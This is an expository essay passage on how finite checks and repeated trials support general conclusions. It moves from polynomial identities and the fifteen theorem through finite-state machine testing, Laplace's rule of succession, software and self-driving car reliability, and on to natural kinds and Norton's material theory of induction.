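Jevons gave the example of the algebraic rule that (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) equals *a*² − *b*². With *a* = 10 and *b* = 7, both sides are 51. He pointed out that trying more numbers would add no certainty, because the algebra already proves the rule for all of them. But nine trials could also have proved it. Neither side contains a power of *a* or *b* higher than the square, so it is enough to test every combination of three values of *a* and three values of *b*. For each of the three values of *b*, if the two sides agree at three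 values of *a*, they agree at every *a*. Then, for any given *a*, they agree at three values of *b*, and so at every *b*.

We can use the rule about *d* + 1 values to find a polynomial's values, but not to show whether they are prime. Three values are enough to identify Euler's formula *n*² + *n* + 41, though forty primes in a row don't show that the next value is prime.

Jevons's other arithmetical example, that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², needs only one checked case. For instance, 1 + 3 = 4, or 2², and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, or 3². Suppose the rule holds for some *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for the next case. It holds for the first case, since 1 = 1², so it holds for all of them. Mathematicians call this method mathematical induction, although it is a form of deduction. Jevons remarked that no amount of labour would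 let a person add up the first billion odd numbers, yet we know that they come to exactly a billion billion.

### Nine numbers that settle the rest

It is less obvious that a few checks could settle whether an expression can produce every positive whole number. A quadratic form, such as *x*² + 2*xy* + 3*y*², is a sum of terms, each a number times the square of a variable or the product of two variables. The form represents a number if it equals that number for some whole-number values of its variables, which may be zero or negative. It is universal if it represents every positive whole number. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that the sum of four squares, *x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *w*², is universal. Three squares are not enough, because no three squares add up to 7.

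In 1993 the mathematician John Conway and William Schneeberger, whom *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) describes as a student in Conway's graduate course that year, found a test that uses only nine numbers:

1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14, 15

By the fifteen theorem, a form that represents all nine is universal if it is positive-definite and integer-matrix. *Uniqueness of the 2-universality Criterion* (2007) includes both conditions in its account of the theorem. A positive-definite form has a value above zero unless every variable is zero. An integer-matrix form has whole-number coefficients, and the coefficient of any product of two different variables is even. *Universality of monomial square forms* (2026) credits the theorem's proof to Manjul Bhargava.

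The sum of four squares meets both conditions. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are sums of ones, and the other six are 5 = 4 + 1, 6 = 4 + 1 + 1, 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, 10 = 9 + 1, 14 = 9 + 4 + 1 and 15 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1. Lagrange's theorem follows from these nine sums and the fifteen theorem.

*Quadratic forms representing all odd positive integers* (2011) outlines Bhargava's method, which classifies the smaller forms that every universal form must contain. A form that represents 1 must contain *x*², possibly after a change of variables. Since *x*² misses 2, a universal form must also contain a further term that 2 requires. The two conditions leave only two possibilities, *x*² + *y*² and *x*² + 2*y*². The first misses 3 and the second misses 5, so each must be extended again, and every stage allows only finitely many extensions. Once the forms have five variables, all of them are universal. The smallest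 numbers that the forms miss along the way are exactly the nine on the list.

One still has to prove that the final forms have no gaps, and this is possible because the gaps to be filled come in families, and one change can fill a whole family. By a theorem of Gauss and Legendre, every positive integer is a sum of three squares except those of the form 4ᵃ(8*b* + 7), such as 7, 15, 23 and 28. Adding a fourth square fills all these gaps. Subtracting 1² from 8*b* + 7 leaves 8*b* + 6, which is a sum of three squares, so 8*b* + 7 is a sum of four. Doubling every variable multiplies the total by four, so repeated doubling gives 4ᵃ(8*b* + 7) as well.

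None of the nine numbers can be left out, because for each of them some form represents every positive whole number except that one. The form *x*² + 2*y*² + 5*z*² + 5*w*², for example, misses only 15. The last two terms can contribute only 0, 5 or 10 to a total of 15, so *x*² + 2*y*² would have to equal 15, 10 or 5, and it can't equal any of these. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan mistakenly included this form in his list of universal forms of this type. Testing it on every number from 16 to a trillion would reveal no exception, but testing it on 15 would show that it fails.

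The nine checks of the fifteen theorem prove that a form is universal only if the form meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to forms such as *x*² + *xy* + *y*², whose product term has an odd coefficient. For positive-definite forms with whole-number coefficients, including odd ones, Bhargava and Jonathan Hanke proved a similar theorem with twenty-nine numbers, the largest of which is 290. According to *Universal quadratic forms and indecomposables in number fields* (2023), that list can't be shortened either. Some form therefore represents every positive whole number except 290, so it would pass all nine checks of the fifteen theorem without being universal.

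Bhargava also proved that a finite check of this kind exists for any infinite set of positive whole numbers, such as the odd numbers or the primes. But it can be very hard to prove which check is sufficient. Jeremy Rouse's proposed test for forms that represent all odd numbers checks whether a form represents the odd numbers from 1 to 451. His proof depends on the assumption that three particular forms, each with three variables, represent every odd number, which the 2023 survey describes as very hard to prove.

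### Machines with a limited number of states

A similar argument applies to machines, provided that someone knows how complicated they can be. In a 1956 paper, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about the inside of a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes this work as the first of its kind. The machines have finitely many internal states, and the present state and the next input determine how the machine responds and which state comes next. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it without any visible response, but pushing the bar once shows which state it is in.

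Suppose a machine has *r* states, no two of which respond alike to every sequence of inputs. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* gives the result that an experiment with *r* − 1 inputs can then distinguish any two of them, and that no smaller number works for every such machine. We can see why *r* − 1 is enough by sorting the states into groups that respond alike to every single input, then to every sequence of two inputs, and so on. The groups can split as the sequences get longer, but they never merge. If no group splits at one step, none will split later, because the response to a longer sequence is the first output followed by the next state's response to a sequence one input shorter. Sorting by single inputs gives at least two groups, and there can never be more than *r*, so the splitting ends by length *r* − 1.

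An engineer can compare two machines by treating them as parts of one larger machine. If the design of a turnstile has two states and the turnstile the engineer built has at most two, the larger machine has at most four, so sequences of three inputs are enough to reveal any difference. The only inputs are a coin and a push, so there are eight such sequences. If the engineer resets the turnstile before each one and it responds correctly to all eight, it will respond correctly to every sequence of coins and pushes, however long, provided the mechanism doesn't change.

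Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a machine is correct. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty machine could behave correctly for the first *N* and differ afterwards. Babbage's imaginary machine does this, following a regular series for as long as its maker likes and then breaking it. But if a machine has only *m* states and keeps receiving the same input, it must return to an earlier state within *m* steps and then repeat itself. So *m* correct outputs in a row prove that all later ones will be correct. Babbage's machine can follow its pattern for a million steps and then break it only if it has more than a million states.

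It's easy to build a machine with more than a million states. Seven wheels with ten positions each have ten million combinations. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each extra true-or-false variable in a program may double the number of states. If the turnstile might have as many as 22 states, the simple method of trying every sequence up to the limit requires sequences of 23 inputs, and there are more than eight million of them.

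One more efficient method is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow developed independently. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), the number of tests it needs grows only polynomially when the machine has no more states than its design. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of extra states the tester allows for. Moore knew about this difficulty and illustrated it with machines that, like combination locks, behave unusually only after one particular sequence of inputs.

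Vaandrager and Melse suggest assuming that every state is within a few steps of familiar ones, instead of limiting the number of states. A tester must be able to reach each state by following one of a given set of input sequences and then adding at most *k* further inputs. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with *k*. They proved that two established ways of choosing tests, designed by other researchers for machines with a limited number of states, also catch every fault under this much weaker assumption. Three other well-known methods sometimes miss faults. The same test results can therefore prove more than was previously known. The tests would still miss a machine with a long hidden combination, because its unusual states are too many steps from the familiar ones.

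### Is this still induction?

In the examples of the polynomials, the quadratic forms and the machines, prior knowledge limits the possibilities, and the checks then eliminate enough of them to leave only one answer. Many polynomials pass through the first five region counts, but only one has degree four or less. Many quadratic forms pass the nine checks, but all of them are universal.

If the limit is among the premises, the reasoning is deductive, because true premises then guarantee the conclusion. Mill would have agreed that it isn't induction, on the ground that nobody believes the conclusion on the evidence of particular instances. That reason fits the triangle better than the circle. A reader could follow the proof about the triangle without looking at the drawing, but the argument from differences depends on the five counts. If the fifth had been 17 instead of 16, the same method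 would have predicted 36 regions for six points.

Mill also applied his view to Newton. When we multiply out (*a* + *b*)ⁿ, each coefficient counts the ways of choosing which brackets supply a *b*. Mill thought that a mathematician of Newton's ability couldn't have compared several powers without noticing this, which would have given him the proof. Mill may be right, but he was guessing how Newton thought. Someone less able could find the pattern in the coefficients without seeing the reason for it, and would then be relying on repeated trial.

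Jevons thought that all reasoning has a single form, in which what is true of one thing is true of another if the two are exactly alike in all material circumstances. He accepted that the resulting certainty is always hypothetical. No triangle in nature has two perfectly equal sides, but if two sides are equal, so are the angles opposite them. Likewise, if the turnstile has at most two states, the eight tests prove that it will always respond correctly. An engineer might know this about its states because she has taken it apart, or merely expect it because similar turnstiles have been simple. In the second case her argument is partly inductive, even though the step from the eight tests to the conclusion is not.

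If, after seeing the results, she is 95 per cent sure that the turnstile has no more than two states, she should be at least 95 per cent sure that it will always respond correctly. A ninth test would add nothing if she were certain of the limit, but since she isn't, it also tests whether the limit is right. Similarly, a person who believes that the region count has degree four can test that belief by drawing six points and counting the regions. If no three chords cross at one point and a careful count gives 32, the degree isn't four.

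## How much can repeated trials establish by themselves?

An engineer who knows that a turnstile has at most two states can prove with eight tests that it works. Testers usually don't know of any such limit and have only a record of trials, such as a thousand successes and no failures. That record can be strong evidence that the next trial will succeed but weak evidence that the next million all will. Probability theory lets us calculate the difference, but every calculation needs an assumption about how the trials are related.

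### Laplace's rule of succession

Jevons introduced the method with a ballot-box that holds four balls, each black or white, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball four times, noting its colour and putting it back each time. Three of the draws are white and one is black, so the box must hold one, two or three white balls. A box with three would give this result with probability 4 × (3/4)³ × 1/4, or 27/64. For a box with two the probability is 16/64, and for a box with one it is 3/64. If the three boxes were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now in the ratio 27 : 16 : 3. The average chance of a white ball on the next draw, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.63.

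The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace extended this to an unlimited number of possible proportions. He assumed that, before any trials, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

Laplace used calculus, but we can get his main results without it. Drop a marker at random on a line that runs from 0 to 1. For each trial, drop another point at random, and count the trial as a success if the point lands to the left of the marker. The marker's position is then the success rate, and every position is equally likely. The first *n* trials all succeed only if the marker is the rightmost of *n* + 1 points. Each point has the same chance of being rightmost, so this happens with probability 1/(*n* + 1). By the same argument, *n* + *m* trials all succeed with probability 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the probability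 that the next *m* trials all succeed when the first *n* have:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single further trial, this probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the rule of succession. After Euler's forty primes in a row, the rule gives a probability of 41/42 that the next value is prime, but it is not.

The formula gives much lower probabilities for long future runs. If the future run is as long as the past one (*m* = *n*), the probability is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is only slightly more than a half however large *n* is. Jevons supposed that the sun had risen a thousand million times. One more sunrise is almost certain, but the chance that the sun will go on rising for as long again is about one half, and for a thousand times as long, about one in a thousand. As *m* grows without limit, the probability falls to zero, so a claim about all future trials has zero probability however long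 the record. Jevons quoted the mathematician Augustus De Morgan to the same effect. He added that these figures apply only to someone who knows nothing about sunrises except how many there have been.

The zero comes from the uniform prior, which spreads the probability over infinitely many success rates. A rate of exactly 1 therefore has probability zero before the trials begin, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If all earlier trials have succeeded, the chances of success in successive trials are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These chances approach one, as Paseau's argument about arithmetic requires, but too slowly, since the product of the first *N* of them is 1/(*N* + 1), which approaches zero as *N* grows.

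The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys argued that a simple law should have some probability of its own from the start. Suppose a person gives a probability of 1 per cent to the claim that every trial succeeds and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over the possible success rates. After 98 successes in a row, the claim's probability is one half, and after 9,800 it is 99 per cent. So repeated trials can strongly support a universal claim if it was at all plausible to begin with. The person still needs a reason for the initial 1 per cent, such as experience of similar classes, and the trials can't provide one.

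### Counters in a bag

A universal claim about a limited number of cases can have some probability even with Laplace's assumption. In *The Principles of Problematic Induction* (1928), the British philosopher C. D. Broad considered a bag of *N* counters. Someone draws *n* of them without putting any back, and all *n* are red. If every possible number of red counters was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next counter is red is again (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), whatever the size of the bag. The chance that every counter in the bag is red is

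(*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

This is Laplace's formula with *m* equal to the number of counters left. If people had examined a million crows out of a hundred million and found them all black, the next crow would almost certainly be black, but the chance that all hundred million are black would be only about 1 per cent. People would have to examine about half of all the crows, and find them all black, to raise that chance to 50 per cent.

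Broad derived these results but rejected the assumption behind them. Before anyone has drawn a counter, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half that the first will be red. The same reasoning gives one half for blue, so the first counter would be certain to be red or blue, even though it might be green. A defender of the rule can list the possible colours in advance, and Jevons gave a version that allows for several outcomes, but the answer then depends on the list. After ten red counters in a row, the chance of another is 11/12 if the only possibilities are red and not red, and 11/20 if there are ten possible colours. Jevons admitted that Laplace's assumption was somewhat arbitrary, but he thought every alternative was more arbitrary.

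Broad preferred to assume that each counter, considered separately, is equally likely to be any of *v* colours. On this assumption, the next counter's chance of being red stays at 1/*v* even after we have drawn a thousand red ones. The chance that the whole bag is red rises with each red counter drawn, but only because one fewer counter remains that might be another colour. Broad found this extremely unsatisfactory, but it follows from his assumption, which makes each counter's colour independent of the others. To learn from the draws, we have to think it possible that something connects the counters' colours, for instance that a factory filled the bag with counters of one colour.

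Broad concluded that every inductive argument presupposes a cause that stays constant through the trials, or changes only in known ways. His example was a counter with a red face and a white face, which may be heavier on one side. Any uneven weight affects every throw, while other influences vary. The results are therefore evidence about the weight and, because the weight stays the same, about later throws too.

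### The rule of three

A tester often wants to show only that failures are rare. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p* and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, we solve

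(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, at most about one tester in twenty would see a clean run and wrongly claim that the rate was lower. Giving a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/*n* would also require a prior. Laplace's uniform prior gives almost exactly the same limit, because it makes the probability that the failure rate is below *p* after *n* clean trials 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹, which is the method's confidence level for *n* + 1 clean trials.

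After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. A product that fails once in a thousand uses would pass all 300 trials about 74 per cent of the time, so this test does little to distinguish it from one that never fails. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, which would take five weeks at one per second. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

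### Machines that must almost never fail

Engineers have required some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single machine would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 machines running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli pointed out that software doesn't wear out, so in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect. They could still use probabilities because inputs vary and a faulty program fails only on certain inputs.

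They also examined whether engineers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But each fault tends to be rarer than the one before, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

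Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, they will almost never be wrong together. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish this independence at the required level, because they would have to show that joint failures are extremely rare, which would take as long as testing a single highly reliable program.

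The number of years depends on how often a system receives inputs and how quickly someone can test each one. For a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate drops to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with aircraft controls that receive ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, including good engineering practice and the structure of the system. Each kind of evidence supported a limited claim, and even combined they often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they thought the message still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Once a simulator can run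 enough trials, the main doubts are whether it reproduces real conditions correctly and whether the method of checking the outputs can be trusted, and running more trials can't settle either.

Littlewood and Strigini denied setting a fixed limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Reliability requirements have also become harder to meet. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, whereas the requirement for a later British reactor design was at most one failure in a billion.

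In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini also gave more weight to the possibility that a program has no faults. Careful design and mathematical proof are mainly evidence for this, rather than for any particular low failure rate. An engineer who relies on such evidence gives the universal claim a probability of its own, as Jeffreys did, and bases it on how the program was made.

### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same mathematics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate, to show with 95 per cent confidence that their own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet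 of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Any large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many test miles would be needed if some crashes were fatal. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If they were 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them.

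Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

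The same record shows much less about deaths alone. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average one or two, and chance could easily hide the difference. Kalra and Paddock were right that it takes a very long time to record enough deaths for a comparison, but a large reduction in serious injuries has become clear much sooner.

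The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, the institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police. Self-driving companies must report minor contacts that ordinary drivers would ignore, so the researchers had to decide which crashes to compare. They judged only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes serious enough to count.

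Critics mostly object to the comparison with human drivers rather than to the number of miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some who point out that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, and who think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a specialist objects to comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo's benchmarks do come from the areas where its cars operate, which answers part of this objection. But more miles in the same conditions wouldn't show how much of the difference comes from the driving software and how much from newer cars and easier trips.

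### Random samples and exchangeable trials

A tester can avoid some of these problems by choosing cases at random. Suppose a buyer draws 300 screws by lottery from a shipment of a million, so that every possible set of 300 is equally likely. If 1 per cent of the screws are defective, the chance that the sample contains no defective ones is about 5 per cent, no matter where the defective screws are in the shipment. The buyer doesn't need to know what causes defects. Someone who tests the 300 screws at the top of the crate can't make the same calculation, because the factory may have packed the output of its best machine last.

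This result would be practically the same for a shipment of a hundred million screws. But the size of the shipment greatly affects the probability that none of the screws is defective. On Laplace's assumption, 300 good screws from a shipment of a million make that probability 301 in 1,000,001, or about 0.03 per cent. The same sample can therefore be good evidence that nearly all the screws are sound but almost no evidence that all of them are.

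The lottery justifies a conclusion only about the screws that had a chance of being drawn. The conclusion doesn't cover next month's shipment unless the buyer has reason to think the factory will make those screws in the same way. Nobody can draw a sample from crows that haven't hatched. Nor can anyone give every whole number the same chance of selection, since infinitely many equal chances can't add up to one.

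Most repeated trials, such as sunrises or aircraft flights, aren't selected at random from all the trials there will ever be. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out that a person can learn from such a series by counting only if they judge the trials to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results carries no information. If three trials produce two successes and one failure, for example, the person must consider the failure equally likely to have come first, second or last.

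De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an unlimited series to be exchangeable must reason as if the trials had a fixed but unknown success rate *p*, with the trials independent once *p* is known. The probability of any particular sequence of *n* trials with *k* successes is then

∫ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*F*(*p*)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and *F* is the person's prior for the rate. If *F* is uniform, this gives Laplace's rule. If *F* puts all its weight on one rate, as for a coin known to be fair, past results tell the person nothing about the next one. Broad's separately coloured counters are exchangeable in this way too. Exchangeability therefore explains why it can be enough to count successes and ignore their order, but it doesn't determine how much anyone should learn from the count.

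Whether a series is exchangeable is a judgement about how alike the trials are, and Jevons gave an example in which they were not alike. Of its 64 chemical elements, 50 were metals, so the rule of succession gave a probability of 51/66, or about 77 per cent, that the next element discovered would be a metal. But Jevons noted that most of the recently discovered elements were metals, so the true probability was doubtless higher. The totals leave out the order of discovery, so a person who expects the trend to continue would do better to give more weight to recent cases.

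### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. If the chicken has had a hundred meals and never missed one, the rule of succession gives a probability of 101/102 that it will get the next. This probability rises with each meal, so it is highest on the morning the owner kills the chicken.

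The calculation does not justify much confidence, even after a hundred days of feeding. Laplace's formula gives the chicken only about an even chance of another hundred meals, and the rule of three allows a daily risk of up to 3 per cent. But the chicken's more serious mistake is to treat the days as exchangeable. The owner is fattening it, so a hundred days of feeding are a reason to expect slaughter soon. Someone who knew the farm would look at what had happened to other chickens there, and would find that hardly any had died of old age.

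Jevons compared events to balls drawn from nature's ballot-box. Watching them gives us some idea of what the box contains, but he insisted that we must also assume nobody changes the contents between our observations and the events we want to predict. Even a comet will keep to its path only if its circumstances stay the same, and Biela's comet had broken in two. Drawing more balls can't rule out a later change, although someone who knows what could alter the box may be able to judge how likely a change is.

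For a program, the "box" includes the inputs as well as the code. Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant and that the tests reproduce actual operating conditions. An unchanged program can start to fail more often when people use it in a situation that produces different inputs.

Waymo's cars show how much results can vary with conditions. They drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence about unmapped country roads. Their record also varies between cities. In the insurance institute's study, their crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4 per cent higher in Austin. Anyone who projected the Phoenix result onto San Francisco would have expected too large a reduction, and more miles in Phoenix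 would not have corrected the mistake.

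## Why can one sample of a chemical element stand for the rest?

Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was a poor guide to its crash rate in San Francisco, but we expect a metal to melt at the same temperature in both cities. Chemistry textbooks give the melting point of bismuth, a metal, as 271 °C, based on measurements of a few samples. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton compared this generalization with another: some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Both go from "some" to "all" and can use the same number of samples, but the one about wax is weak.

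Bismuth is a chemical element, so every sample consists of the same kind of atom, whereas "wax" covers various mixtures of hydrocarbons. This clearly helps explain why one sample can stand for the rest with bismuth but not with wax. It is harder to say exactly what a person must know before one sample is enough, and how they could learn it.

### Natural kinds

Mill distinguished two sorts of class. White things share only their whiteness and whatever depends on it, so learning that snow is cold gives no reason to expect chalk to be cold. Pieces of sulphur share a great many properties, which Mill thought a hundred generations of study had not exhausted. He called classes like sulphur real Kinds, and philosophers now usually call them natural kinds. Their members share many properties for a common reason. Every sulphur atom has sixteen protons and therefore normally sixteen electrons, which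 largely determine how it combines with other atoms.

Crows are also a kind by Mill's standard, since they share countless details of anatomy and behaviour. But one black crow doesn't show that all crows are black. So whether one member of a kind can justify a conclusion about the rest must also depend on which property we want to generalise.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), used kinds to explain a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel had raised. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it should also support the first, even though it seems irrelevant to the colour of ravens. Quine replied that non-ravens don't form a kind, and neither do non-black things, so the leaf supports neither statement. He thought that people are born with a sense of which things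 belong together, and that natural selection favoured this sense because it led to successful predictions. Science then improves on it. Whales look like fish, for example, but grouping them with cows as mammals gives better predictions about how they breathe.

Chemical elements are unusual among kinds because a single property defines each one. An atom is bismuth if and only if it has 83 protons, but no single property belongs to all crows and nothing else. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that many classes with only a cluster of typical properties, including some social ones, should be treated like natural kinds. In his view, some process keeps the properties together. Crows inherit their genes from common ancestors and breed with one another, so most crows have most of the typical properties, but a bird that lacks one can still be a crow. An inference from one member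 of such a kind to the others is at best usually right, and its reliability depends on how firmly the process fixes the property.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes inference through kinds from inference based on random samples. A random sample, such as the buyer's 300 screws, must be large enough, but nobody needs to know what the objects have in common. A chemist who melts one piece of bismuth needn't pick it at random, and melting another adds little. But she does need to know that the pieces belong to a suitable kind, and that members of that kind have the same melting point.

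This helps explain why the evidence about crows was so weak. The birds people happened to see weren't a random sample of all crows, so their number didn't matter as much as it would have in a lottery. People also had no good reason to think that being a crow fixes a bird's colour.

### One case and a rule

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, formalised what someone must know to generalise from a single case. In one of their examples, two cars share the same make, model, design, engine, year and condition. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could easily be blue. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the argument about value is good.

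Davies and Russell, who were both computer scientists, set two requirements for the missing knowledge. It must be strong enough to make the conclusion follow, but not so strong that nobody needs to examine the first car. A person who already knew that all cars of this description are worth $3,500 could value the second car without hearing about the first. It is enough to know that the description fixes the value, whatever the value may be. Davies and Russell called this relation determination. If *P* is the attribute that cases share and *Q* is the attribute we want to infer, its simplest form is:

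For all *x* and *y*, if *P*(*x*) = *P*(*y*), then *Q*(*x*) = *Q*(*y*)

Let *P* be the element a sample consists of, and *Q* the sample's melting point at normal pressure. Suppose that samples of the same element always have the same melting point, and that a chemist finds that sample *a*, which is bismuth, melts at 271 °C. If *b* is any other sample of bismuth, then *P*(*a*) = *P*(*b*), so *Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*b*). Every sample of bismuth therefore melts at 271 °C at normal pressure.

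This argument is deductively valid. The rule alone doesn't determine whether bismuth melts at 271 °C or 2,000 °C, but together with one measurement it gives the melting point of every sample, including future ones. With the same rule, the chemist can fill in a whole table of melting points by measuring one sample of each element. Davies and Russell made a similar point about a database with 7,500 models of car, in which one determination rule and one example of each model can replace 7,500 separate laws about resale values.

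A reasoner can also use the rule to decide which similarities to ignore. In another of Davies and Russell's examples, a program has to work out what language Jack speaks. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is a woman and slightly shorter, but she is British and speaks English. Giuseppe has more in common with Jack, but the program has the rule that nationality determines native language, so it concludes from Jill's case that Jack speaks English. Davies and Russell excluded the Swiss from this rule, and it obviously has other exceptions.

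*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes the result of this analysis as purely deductive, which may disappoint readers who wanted an account of induction. All the uncertainty is now about whether the rule holds, just as the engineer's uncertainty about her turnstile was all about whether the limit on its states held. Davies and Russell mostly left open how people learn such rules. They suggested that a reasoner could deduce a rule from other knowledge, generalise from narrower rules, or measure how often cases that agree on *P* also agree on *Q*.

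Most everyday rules of this sort have exceptions. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance (1988)* proposes a statistical counterpart of determination called "uniformity". One simple measure of this kind is how often two random cases with the same *P* also have the same *Q*. In a country where 70 per cent of people speak one language and 30 per cent another, two random citizens share a language 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so inferring one citizen's language from another's would be right only slightly more than half the time.

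We can make a determination rule safer by including more in *P*, but it then covers fewer cases. Sulphur, for example, can form different kinds of crystal that melt at different temperatures, so "sulphur" alone doesn't determine a melting point. "Sulphur in this crystal form" is a safer choice of *P*, but a measurement then applies only to sulphur in that form. If *P* included a sample's serial number, the rule would be completely safe but useless, because no other sample would have the same *P*. This is Mill's difficulty of finding the right description. A good description includes everything that affects the property and as little else as possible.

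### Norton's licensing facts

Norton thinks the contrast between bismuth and wax shows that there are no universal rules of induction. The rule "Some A's are B, so all A's are B" is too permissive, and he argues that no general condition can fix it. If we allow the inference only when the A's are uniform, we have to explain what "uniform" means. Without mentioning particular facts about bismuth or wax, we can only say "alike in whatever way makes the inference work", which is circular. Restricting the rule to natural kinds raises a similar problem, because people often define natural kinds as classes that support induction.

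Norton argues instead that every good induction depends on some fact about its own subject. Chemists can generalise from a few samples of bismuth because samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, but there is no corresponding fact about wax. The uniformity of elements makes the chemist's inference good whether or not the chemist has it in mind, and it supports conclusions only in its own field. Norton sums this up as "all induction is local". He calls his theory material because it holds that an induction's strength comes from its subject matter rather than its form.

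McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees with Norton that the search for a formal theory of induction has caused endless trouble, but disputes Norton's claim that philosophers have pursued one for thousands of years. He finds a rich tradition of non-formal accounts that goes back to Aristotle.

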